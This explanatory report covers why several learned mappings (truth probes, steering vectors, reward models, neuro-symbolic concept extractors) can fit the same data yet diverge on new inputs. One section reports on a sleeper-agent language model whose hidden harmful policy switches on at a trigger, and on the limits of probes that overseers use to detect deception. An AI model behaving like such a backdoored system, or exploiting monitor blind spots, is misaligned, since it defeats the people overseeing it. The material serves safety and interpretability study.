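# Non-unique concept correspondences in AI systems, and how they lead to different behavior

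## What does it mean to match a learned representation to a concept?

A neural network turns every input into numbers. A language model, for example, computes a vector of several thousand numbers at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), and these numbers determine the text it produces next. The numbers aren't labeled with human concepts, so anyone who wants to know whether the network represents a sentence as true, or to push its output toward helpfulness, has to fit a rule that links the numbers to the concept. The correspondence between network and concept is non-unique when several such rules fit the available data about equally well but disagree outside that data.

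A network's *representation* of an input is the vector of internal activations it computes for that input. The *target concept* is the human notion, such as "this statement is true". A *mapping*, sometimes called a correspondence, is the fitted rule that connects the representation to the target concept.

### A probe for truth

The simplest mapping is a linear probe. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the general method of training a classifier to predict some external property from a network's internal representations. Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version.

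Truth has become a common target. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, feed a language model sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." and record the activations at the final token, the full stop, where the network has had access to the whole sentence. In their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this gives a vector h of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. A probe for one layer consists of a weight vector w of the same length and a constant b:

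score = w·h + b

The dot product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) then converts the score w·h + b into a probability that the statement is true, so a positive score means "more likely true than false". To fit the probe, a researcher collects labeled statements and adjusts w and b to minimize the loss, a measure of the gap between predicted probabilities and labels. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation μ first and leave out the constant, which is equivalent to setting b = −w·μ. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, which is why researchers call it a "truth direction".

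*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) computes w differently, by subtracting the average representation of false statements from the average representation of true ones. In the larger models studied, this probe generalized to new datasets about as well as one fitted by logistic regression, although the two methods can produce different vectors.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect a direction of this kind. It describes a one-layer toy model trained on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. Telling the two apart helps to predict the next tokens, and the model learned to separate them linearly. This shows one way such a direction could form, but only in a simple setting, and it doesn't establish what a probe picks up in a large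 model.

Researchers usually report fit as accuracy or as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Accuracy is the share of held-out statements that the probe classifies correctly, and it depends on the cut-off and therefore on b. AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so it doesn't depend on either. For example, if two true statements score 2.0 and 0.5 and two false ones score 1.0 and −1.0, the probe ranks three of the four true–false pairs correctly, giving an AUROC of 0.75. With a cut-off at zero, its accuracy is also 75%. Adding 1.5 to b makes all four scores positive, which lowers accuracy to 50% but leaves AUROC at 0.75.

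An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. Poulis and colleagues observed this when they applied some probes fitted on plain statements to negated ones. Inputs that resemble those used for fitting, such as the held-out statements in an ordinary test, are *in-distribution*. Inputs that don't, such as these negated statements, are *out-of-distribution*.

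### Reading, comparing and scoring

A truth probe reads a concept from a network, and its weight vector can also be used to change the network's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations can shift behavior toward the concept. A vector used in this way is called a *steering vector*.

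Researchers also fit mappings between networks. They feed the same inputs to networks A and B and look for a matrix M and a constant vector c such that M·h_A + c is close to h_B. Barez and colleagues review older research on whether networks with different random starting weights learn the same representations up to a reordering, a rotation or another linear transformation. In *stitching*, a small trained map of this sort joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. An alignment map from A to B can also convert a truth probe for B into a truth probe for A, with the score w_B·(M·h_A + c) + b. If several choices of M fit equally well, this method gives several truth probes for A.

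*Reward models* use a mapping to score outputs. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer produces a single number, r = w·h + b, instead of a next-token prediction. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), and training raises that probability for the answers people chose. This training changes h as well as w, whereas fitting a probe leaves the network unchanged. Developers test the reward model on held-out comparisons, then use its scores to select or train the behavior of another model, the *policy*. Any difference between two reward models that do equally well on the test can therefore affect what the policy does.

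### Many mappings, one test

Let L(g) be the loss of a mapping g on the available data, and L* the lowest loss that any mapping of the chosen type achieves. The *candidate set* contains every mapping that comes within a small tolerance ε of the best:

candidate set = { g : L(g) ≤ L* + ε }

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives this definition under the name "Rashomon set". The tolerance is a choice. In an example from *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), a tolerance of 0.01 means staying within 1% of the best model's accuracy. If the tolerance is too high, the candidates are not really tied. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) propose checking whether small differences on the ordinary test already predict which models do well on a harder one. If they do, the set is too permissive.

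A large set of candidate mappings can be harmless. For example, doubling both w and b changes every score but no verdict. *Underdetermination* means that the set contains mappings that differ in more than name or scale. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not distinguish truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements. Suppose one probe tracks truth and another tracks common belief. Both pass on uncontroversial statements, where they always agree, but they give different verdicts on "bats are blind", which is false but widely believed. This report uses *divergence* for any such difference in outputs, decisions or trained policies that results from the choice of candidate. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that, without further assumptions, no method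 can separate two concepts that coincide completely in the data, although in theory even a couple of examples where the concepts differ can be enough.

Underdetermination is different from error. If one probe classifies 60% of held-out statements correctly and another classifies 95%, we can tell from the test which is worse. When the correspondence is underdetermined, every candidate passes the same test, and a larger test of the same kind doesn't help us choose between them.

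D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification, in which a training procedure could return many equally good predictors, from structural failure. Their example of structural failure is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so the best-scoring predictor had to use it, and retraining would reproduce the fault. An underspecified procedure, by contrast, may return a sound predictor on one run and a faulty one on the next.

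Epidemic forecasting offers an example simple enough to work out by hand. In the standard model, a disease has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data reveal only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with a five-day infectious period gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.4 with a ten-day period. The two settings fit the early curve equally well, but the model predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak with the shorter period and about 40% with the longer one. A forecaster can't determine which peak to expect from the early data alone, but could do so by learning from another source how long patients stay infectious.

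### From translation to machine learning

Well before engineers met this problem, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine illustrated it with a linguist trying to translate an entirely unknown language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the example. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". Further trials support this guess, since the speaker assents to "gavagai?" when a rabbit is present and dissents when an owl is. But a second linguist writes down "undetached rabbit part", and every trial supports that translation too, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one.

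Quine argued that we can't settle the translation of "gavagai" by pointing to the ear, then to the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The question relies on a translation of "is the same as", and the native phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor pressed improved versions of the objection that such tests can settle the translation. Defenders of Quine such as Christopher Hookway answered that one can always adjust the rival translation to fit, however odd it becomes. In later passages collected in the course handout *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), Quine extended the point to whole translation manuals, arguing that two manuals might predict exactly the same behavior even though each contained translations that the other's author would reject.

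Quine's conclusion about translation is stronger than work on probes requires. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, he claimed that there is no fact of the matter about the right translation, not merely that the linguist cannot find it. Noam Chomsky objected that all theories go beyond their evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation stays open even after one has settled on a complete theory of nature. The dispute matters less for AI systems, where the practical difficulty arises whenever the available evidence fits more than one mapping between representations and concepts. Whether a network has a determinate concept of truth is a further question. Researchers also have evidence that Quine's linguist lacked, since they can inspect and alter the network's internals.

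In statistics, Breiman (2001) named the existence of many different models with about equal error the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best regression equation that uses five. There are about 140,000 combinations, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman gave three illustrative equations that have almost no variables in common, each implying a different account of which variables matter. Breiman also trained one small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and the runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) studies the set of near-equal models itself.

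D'Amour and colleagues repeated Breiman's exercise on modern systems. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed between runs. The copies performed nearly identically on ordinary test images, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

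They also counted how often two copies gave different answers. A pair disagreed on 16% of images in ImageNet and 51% in ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The copies' overall accuracies on ObjectNet were still within a few tenths of a percentage point of one another, so an average score can hide a great deal of disagreement. Some of that disagreement is to be expected, because the classifiers were right on only a quarter of ObjectNet images, and two copies can both be wrong but give different answers. Copies of a larger model with far more pretraining disagreed less often, on 6% of ImageNet images and 25% of ObjectNet images.

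It is less clear how far this applies to concept mappings, because the experiment compared whole networks, each with its own representations, while a probe works on a representation that is already fixed. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, suggests that the effect may be weaker where labels contain no noise, and there is little noise in labels for questions such as whether Paris is in France. However, D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, argues that the problem has not shrunk as accuracy has improved, because the gains came from increasingly flexible models, which have more ways to reach the same score. These views differ partly in their definitions. As Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) explain in *Predicting is not Understanding*, work on Rashomon sets concerns models that perform equally well on familiar data, while underspecification concerns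 how those models behave on unfamiliar data. The ResNet copies behaved differently from one another even though photographs have clean labels in Rudin's sense.

Breiman suggested averaging the competing models. D'Amour agrees that averaging adds stability and often improves accuracy, but doubts that it solves the underlying problem, because an average of contradictory explanations is rarely the correct explanation. The average could do worse than the best single copy where the copies varied most on the harder tests.

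### What an overseer relies on

AI safety researchers want to map learned representations to concepts such as "honest", "harmful" and "deceptive". An overseer who uses such a mapping relies on whichever candidate the fitting procedure returns. The layer, example statements, fitting method and random seed can all affect which candidate it returns. Barez and colleagues accept using probes to show that information is present, or as an early warning before closer analysis, but they list judging a model's alignment or safety from probe results as an inappropriate use.

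The same survey reports a success with a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, switches on a hidden harmful policy. Researchers built a detector from pairs of short exchanges in which the assistant is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and answers yes in one version and no in the other. They subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other to get a direction. Scores along this direction distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior.

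The proposed explanation for this result is that the two kinds of input lay so far apart in the network's activations that many different directions would have separated them. Nearly all the candidate mappings agreed on those inputs, so it hardly mattered which one was chosen. An overseer who fits an honesty probe on clear-cut cases and then applies it to subtler ones can't assume the gap will be as wide, and the probe's held-out score will look equally good whether or not it is.

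## Why can several mappings fit the same data equally well?

Several mappings can fit the same data equally well for three main reasons. The activations used for fitting may not vary in some directions, so the data don't constrain a probe's weights along those directions. Two features may always occur together in the data, so a mapping can use either one. Or the task may have a symmetry, meaning that swapping two concepts doesn't change any label. More varied examples could resolve the first two cases, but no number of examples would resolve a symmetry.

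### Directions in which the data do not vary

Suppose a network represents each input with three numbers, and the third is zero for every statement of the kind used to train a probe. Each such statement gets the same score from a probe with weights w = (1, 0, 0) as from one with weights w′ = (1, 0, 5), because the third weight always multiplies zero. The two probes therefore have the same loss, accuracy and AUROC on the training set and on held-out statements of the same kind. But for a new input with activations (1, 0, −1), the score is 1 with w and 1 − 5 = −4 with w′. With a cut-off at zero, w classifies the input as true and w′ classifies it as false.

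The same thing happens in a real network whenever there is a direction v for which v·h is the same for every input in the data. Adding any multiple of v to w shifts all the scores by the same constant, which adjusting b can cancel. The activations of n statements can vary in at most n − 1 dimensions, so a training set of 1,000 statements leaves at least 3,097 independent directions like v in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space. A held-out test can rule out some of the resulting probes, because the activations of new statements usually vary in some of these directions. The probes that still fit equally well after testing differ along directions in which the activations don't vary for the whole class of inputs.

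Estimates of how much of the available space activations fill vary widely. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) examined six language models and found that 30 directions, in a space of roughly 5,000 dimensions, accounted for 40–90% of the variation in their activations. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) estimated an "effective dimension", roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation. On one set of prompts, it was between 33 and 65 for a part of the activations that spans thousands of dimensions, and it didn't grow with the width of the network. But *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), which collected 10 million activation vectors per activation type from a large text collection, put the effective rank of the main activations in a middle layer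 of Llama-3.1-8B at around 90% of the maximum. These studies differ in both their measures and their inputs. A probe fitted on a few hundred sentences of the same form has inputs closer to the narrow prompts than to general text.

The same problem can arise when the training data vary slightly along a direction. If the third activation in the example varied between −0.01 and 0.01, the scores from w and w′ would differ by at most 0.05. This could change a verdict only for statements already within 0.05 of the cut-off, so both probes would normally stay in the candidate set. On the new input, where the third activation is 100 times larger than any in training, their scores still differ by 5. Many fitting procedures penalize long weight vectors and would return w (length 1) over w′ (length about 5.1), but the data provide no evidence that this choice is correct.

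Different steering vectors can have the same effect because the later layers of a network may not respond to every direction in its activations. Adding a vector s to the activations changes the output by approximately J·s, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) holds the rate at which each output changes with each activation. If J·n = 0 for some vector n, adding any multiple of n to s leaves this first-order effect unchanged. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on two models and five traits and found many geometrically distinct vectors with the same effect on behavior. The vectors did steer the models in the intended direction, so the non-uniqueness is harmless if that effect is the only goal, but it matters for any claim that a particular vector is the network's representation of a concept.

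The paper acknowledges that the experiment estimated the free directions from the variation in activations and did not directly verify that the later layers ignore them. A direction may show little variation merely because none of the inputs exercised it, and the later layers may respond strongly when a steering vector shifts the activations along it.

### Features that always occur together

Marks and Tegmark's uncontroversial statements could not separate truth from common belief, and a small calculation shows why. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let k be +1 for a statement most people believe and −1 for one they don't. Suppose the network stores the two features on separate axes, so that h = (t, k). In the training data t always equals k. Every probe of the form w = (a, 1 − a) then gives the score

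a·t + (1 − a)·k = t

and classifies every training statement correctly. With a = 1 the probe reads truth alone, with a = 0 it reads belief alone, and values in between give a blend. For "bats are blind", t is −1 and k is +1, so the score is 1 − 2a. The verdict is "false" if a is above 0.5 and "true" if it is below.

For a linear probe, this is a special case of a flat direction. The training activations are all either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so they never vary along (1, −1). This case is harder to notice because each feature varies a lot and each probe has a plausible interpretation. Penalizing long weight vectors doesn't help, because the shortest vector in the family is (0.5, 0.5), which gives "bats are blind" a score of zero.

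Several mappings can fit about equally well even when the features they track differ on some examples. If truth and belief agree on 990 of 1,000 statements, a perfect belief probe scores 99% when tested against truth labels. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the candidate set includes both this probe and a perfect truth probe. If around 1% of the labels are wrong, a researcher might also mistake the ten statements that distinguish truth from belief for labeling errors.

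*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces test tasks in which several mappings fit the data equally well. In one task, each input is a set of images showing squares, triangles and circles in three colors, and the model has to decide whether the images share a pattern, which can involve shape or color. When either is enough to give the right answer, a model can easily confuse one with the other, because its answers remain correct.

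Some ties of this sort disappear with a few more examples. Suppose a system learns to recognize handwritten digits only from their sums, and its training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Identifying all four digits correctly fits these data, but so does reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. There are ten ways to split 9 between two digits and six ways to split 5, so 60 readings fit. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct one.

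Other mappings still fit equally well even when the data include every possible sum. If the network processes both digits together, it can output the left digit as the right one and vice versa. Addition gives the same result in either order, so this swap can't be detected from any set of sums.

### Symmetry in the task

The most developed theory of such ties concerns *neuro-symbolic* systems, which combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review this work. The systems they consider have two parts. A *concept extractor*, usually a neural network, takes an input x, such as a dashcam image, and outputs probabilities for a set of concepts c. An *inference layer* then applies a rule, which the designers supply in advance, to turn the concepts into a label y:

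p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) · p(c | x)

Their running example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the extractor assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, treating the two as independent. The probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the inference layer outputs "stop" with probability 0.92.

Developers usually train such a system on images labeled only "stop" or "go", because marking every concept in every image is expensive. Training adjusts the extractor to raise the probability of the correct label. The "pedestrian" output gets its name from the designers' rule, and the training objective doesn't compare that output with actual pedestrians.

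To describe what the extractor has learned, let g be the true combination of concepts in an image. A *concept remapping* α gives the learned concept values that stand in for each g. Formally, α(g) is the extractor's average output over all images whose true concepts are g. If the extractor works as intended, α(g) = g for every combination. A *reasoning shortcut* is a remapping that differs from the intended one but still gives the right label for every combination in the training data:

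β(α(g)) = β(g)

where β is the rule in the inference layer. The extractor could, for instance, output "red light" whenever there is a pedestrian. The car would still stop, and the label would still be correct.

Several mappings can fit equally well no matter how much data there is. A system achieves the best possible fit exactly when its label probabilities match the true ones on all inputs. Suppose two different concept combinations, such as "pedestrian only" and "red light only", lead to the same label. If the correct extractor is changed to output the second combination for every image of the first kind, every label probability stays the same, so the altered extractor fits exactly as well. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, and Marconato and colleagues state the result for infinite data. The concept extractor is therefore *non-identifiable*, meaning that the labels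 and the rule together don't determine it.

The same review covers a 2024 analysis by Yang and colleagues, in which the loss on labels can be zero while the loss on concepts is arbitrarily large. This can happen if the extractor is flexible enough and some label in the data is compatible with more than one combination of concepts.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved a theorem that gives the number of deterministic remappings that fit the data. A deterministic remapping α sends each true combination g to a single learned combination, and it fits if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data. The intended remapping always fits, so subtracting 1 gives the number of deterministic shortcuts.

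The count has a simple formula if the training data cover every combination and the extractor can implement any remapping. Let N_y be the number of concept combinations that lead to label y. Each of these can go to any of the N_y combinations with the same label, which gives N_y to the power N_y possibilities. The total is the product over all labels:

number of remappings that fit = Π_y N_y^(N_y)

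The driving rule has four combinations of pedestrian and red light. Only the combination with neither present leads to "go", so it has to map to itself. The other three lead to "stop", and each can map to any of those three. That makes 1 · 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 remappings that get every label right, out of 4⁴ = 256. One is the intended remapping and the other 26 are shortcuts.

How bad the ambiguity is depends on the rule. Suppose the car had four responses, one for each combination of pedestrian and red light. Each label would then have only one compatible combination, and the formula would give 1 · 1 · 1 · 1 = 1, leaving no shortcuts. Extra tasks, labels for the concepts themselves and restrictions on the extractor's structure can also reduce the count.

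Under realistic rules, the number of remappings that fit the data can be enormous. Marconato and colleagues (2023) applied the formula to BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes annotated with 21 binary concepts. For the labels "move forward" and "stop", one combination of concepts is compatible with neither action, seven with moving forward and 280 with stopping. The number of remappings that fit is therefore 1 · 7⁷ · 280²⁸⁰, or roughly 10⁶⁹¹.

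This count of possibilities doesn't measure how likely training is to produce any of them. A system can still learn the intended concepts when shortcuts are available. But experiments in the same paper found shortcuts even with large, unbiased datasets. The 2026 review lists many other cases from standard benchmarks, but notes that their frequency in real applications is hard to gauge.

The theorem also leaves out extractors that spread their probability over several combinations. For any image that calls for stopping, an extractor could assign 50% to "pedestrian only" and 50% to "red light only". Both lead to "stop", so the label is still certain. In a system based on probabilistic logic, any mixture of remappings that fit the data also fits the data, so if two remappings fit, infinitely many mixtures do too. Some architectures can't express every mixture. If the extractor has to predict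 the concepts independently and gives each a probability of 50%, there is a 25% chance that neither is present, so the probability of "stop" falls to 75%.

If there are no deterministic shortcuts, a system that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the intended concepts, provided that its inference layer meets a condition called extremality. Roughly, this means that the system can't become more certain of a label by dividing its probability between concept combinations that lead to different labels. Inference layers based on probabilistic logic meet this condition, so removing the deterministic shortcuts from these systems also removes the mixtures.

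### When the rule changes

None of the 26 shortcuts affects the car's decisions under the original rule. They become a problem when someone reuses the extractor with a different rule. In the 2023 paper's example, an autonomous ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The table shows what happens if the extractor swaps the two concepts, or if it outputs "red light only" for every hazard.

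| On the road | Ordinary rule, all three extractors | Emergency rule, correct concepts | Emergency rule, concepts swapped | Emergency rule, every hazard read as a red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Stop | Go | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | **Go** | **Go** |
| Both | Stop | Stop | Stop | **Go** |

The 27 remappings fall into three groups under the emergency rule. Four of them, including the intended one, still give the right decision in all four situations. Another eight make the ambulance stop unnecessarily at red lights but never endanger a pedestrian. The remaining 15 make it drive on in at least one situation where a pedestrian is in the road.

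A shortcut can mislead people even if the rule never changes. For example, a car that stopped for a pedestrian may report a red light as the reason. Formal verification can mislead people in the same way. A proof that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" output is on doesn't guarantee that it stops for real pedestrians if that output means something else.

### How hard is it to check for shortcuts?

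Listing the remappings by hand is easy with two concepts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, studied how hard the problem becomes in general. They treat a task as a set of constraints on which network output stands for which concept, and they mostly consider one-to-one assignments. Under this restriction, the driving rule has only one shortcut, the swap, because only renamings of whole concepts count.

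One of their examples has four outputs, which should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The constraints require the first and last digits to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. The first output can stand for any of the four digits, which fixes the last one. The second output can then stand for either of the two remaining digits, which fixes the third. So there are 4 × 2 = 8 valid assignments, seven of which are shortcuts.

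Takemura and colleagues proved that if a task has no shortcuts, no two of its concepts can be swapped, but that a task can still have shortcuts even when no two concepts can be swapped. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the only constraint is that each is one more than the previous output, counting 0 as the number after 2. Swapping any two digits violates the constraint. But replacing each digit with the next one gives 1, 2, 0, which satisfies it, and doing so again gives 2, 0, 1, which also satisfies it.

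They then proved that deciding whether the intended assignment is unique is *coNP-complete*. A single alternative disproves uniqueness and can be checked quickly, but proving uniqueness requires ruling out every alternative. The proof converts any logical formula into a task whose shortcuts correspond exactly to the ways of making the formula true. The intended assignment is therefore unique exactly when the formula can never be true, which is a well-known coNP-complete problem to decide. An algorithm that always settled uniqueness in polynomial time would imply that P = NP.

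Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. It is NP-hard to find the smallest set of additional constraints, chosen from a given list, that removes every shortcut.

These are worst-case results, and particular tasks can be much easier. Takemura and colleagues ran a solver on eight benchmarks with up to 21 outputs, stopping each search after 10,000 alternatives. Every search took less than a second. Requiring a one-to-one assignment eliminated all the shortcuts in two benchmarks, both based on arithmetic. Even with that requirement, the searches on the two driving benchmarks reached the 10,000 limit. Those two searches used only a few synthetic examples, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.

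### Where language models depart from the theory

The counting theorem assumes that the label depends on the input only through the concepts, that each input determines its concepts unambiguously, and that each combination of concepts leads to exactly one label. The theory also assumes that the designers have supplied the correct rule and that the learned concepts have the same possible values as the true ones. The basic non-identifiability result doesn't require unambiguous concepts or a single label per combination, but it does assume that the extractor is flexible enough to learn the alternatives.

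A language model has no separate inference layer with a known rule, so there is no β to put into the formula, and we can't use the theorem to calculate how many mappings fit the model's concept of honesty. Takemura and colleagues' analysis excludes representations learned end to end, and Bortolotti and colleagues say reasoning shortcuts are not well-defined for purely neural networks. They still consider the underlying concern relevant, since part of an image network could respond to both red lights and pedestrians without distinguishing them.

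If a system learns its rule as well as its concepts, there can be far more ways to fit the labels. It might exchange two concepts and change the rule to match, which is harmless once someone renames the outputs. It might also learn wrong concepts and a wrong rule that together give the right labels. The 2026 review calls these wrong combinations *joint reasoning shortcuts*, and reports that a system given concept labels can learn accurate concepts without necessarily learning the correct rule.

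Many of the concepts that matter for language models also violate the assumptions about the data. Two people can disagree about whether the same answer is helpful, so the same combination of concepts may lead to different labels. The 2023 paper shows that, in that case, some solutions can fall outside the mixtures of deterministic remappings that fit the data, and these may even be the only solutions. Counting deterministic shortcuts would then miss them.

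Large-scale pretraining may reduce the ambiguity. Marconato and colleagues expect it to work partly like direct concept labels and partly like training on many tasks at once, since a model has to distinguish colors and shapes to match huge numbers of images with captions. However, they cite findings that pretrained models misidentify some basic visual concepts. They also cite evidence that language models asked to solve a problem by writing out symbols and a program can get the right answer even when the symbols don't match the input. It is not yet known whether large models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense.

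How well the theory applies to a mapping fitted to a language model depends on the supervision. An ordinary truth probe learns from labels for truth itself, so swapping "true" and "false" would get every label wrong. When several such probes fit equally well, the cause is flat directions or coinciding features. Symmetry becomes a cause again when the supervision is indirect. Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe without labels and requires only that a statement and its negation receive opposite verdicts. Reversing every verdict meets that requirement equally well, so the method can't determine which side is "true". Human preferences are also indirect evidence, since a comparison records which answer someone chose but not whether they chose it for its accuracy, tone or length.

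## When does the choice between mappings change what a system does?

The choice between mappings matters when the candidates differ in a way that affects the task on the inputs the system receives. Two truth probes with seemingly unrelated weight vectors can classify every statement identically. Two steering vectors can improve the same behavior but have opposite effects on another. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on near-equal models, reserves the term "multiplicity" for variation that matters in context. It notes that conflicting predictions can do harm in medical or legal decisions but are not inherently bad.

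### How much uniqueness does each use need?

An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't distinguish. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetic and one not. Someone who can only look at them and weigh them can't tell them apart, but someone with a magnet can. Two mappings can likewise be equivalent under one test and different under another.

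Joshi and colleagues propose that each use of a mapping needs its own degree of uniqueness. Suppose one method describes a model's activations with two coordinates, sentiment p and formality f, and another describes the same activations with p + f and p − f. A classifier can recover p from the second pair by adding the coordinates and dividing by 2, so it can classify sentiment identically from either description. But suppose someone edits the model by raising the first coordinate by 1 and leaving the second unchanged. Under the first description, this edit raises sentiment by 1 and doesn't change formality, while under the second it raises both by 0.5.

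Binary classification still works after any *affine* recoding, meaning an invertible linear transformation plus a constant shift, as long as the classifier's weights change to match. Steering requires what Joshi and colleagues call *blockwise* uniqueness. A concept such as sentiment may occupy several coordinates, which can be mixed with one another if the goal is to shift sentiment as a whole, but not with the coordinates for formality. Knowledge editing, which changes individual facts stored in a model, requires *elementwise* uniqueness, where each coordinate stands for one thing and candidate mappings differ only in the order and scale of their coordinates.

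This is a proposal, and Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question how much uniqueness reliable steering or editing needs in practice. The proposal concerns recodings that hold for every input. Truth and common belief match only on some statements, so neither is a recoding of the other, and a classifier that confuses them will still make mistakes.

### Counting conflicting verdicts

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced two measures of disagreement within a candidate set. Both start from a baseline classifier h₀, the one a developer would normally deploy. *Ambiguity* is the share of examples on which at least one candidate contradicts the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of examples on which any single candidate contradicts it:

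ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max_h 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max_h (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they agree. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 data points in four groups of 25 and four linear classifiers, A to D:

| Features of the group | Correct label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | **+** |
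| (0, 1) | + | + | + | **−** | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | **−** | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | **+** | − | − | − |

Each classifier gets one group wrong (in bold), for an accuracy of 75%, and no linear classifier does better. Any two disagree on two groups, so discrepancy is 50%. But ambiguity is 100% whichever classifier is the baseline, because at least one other classifier disagrees with it on each group.

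Real data can also produce a wide gap between the two measures. On ProPublica's COMPAS dataset, which concerns whether defendants will reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a linear classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but contradicted it for over 17% of people. Across all the candidates, the choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people. They searched the candidate set exactly, because a random sample can miss the models that disagree most.

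Discrepancy has an upper limit that depends on accuracy. When there are only two possible verdicts, two classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong. If the baseline has an error rate of R, and the candidates' error rates are at most R + ε, then

discrepancy ≤ 2R + ε

In the example above, the limit is 2 × 25% = 50%, which the classifiers reach. For a truth probe with a 1% error rate and a tolerance of one percentage point, the limit is 3%. Ambiguity can exceed the limit because different candidates can disagree with the baseline on different examples.

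This limit is of little use for new inputs, where the error rates may be much higher. For example, the probes for truth and common belief have zero discrepancy only on uncontroversial statements. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases like this, in which models reach the same decision from different features. The paper measures ambiguity on held-out examples instead of training data.

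Probes that give the same verdicts can still give different scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to estimated probabilities by counting the examples for which the estimate changes by at least a chosen amount. Doubling a probe's weights and constant changes no verdict, but it raises a score of 1 to 2, and the estimated probability from 0.73 to 0.88. A reviewer who checks every answer with a probability above 0.8 would check this answer only if the doubled probe were used.

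### Which differences between probes matter on new data?

Researchers often compare probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The comparison can be misleading. The earlier probes w = (1, 0, 0) and w′ = (1, 0, 5) have a cosine of about 0.2, yet they give identical scores if the third activation is always zero.

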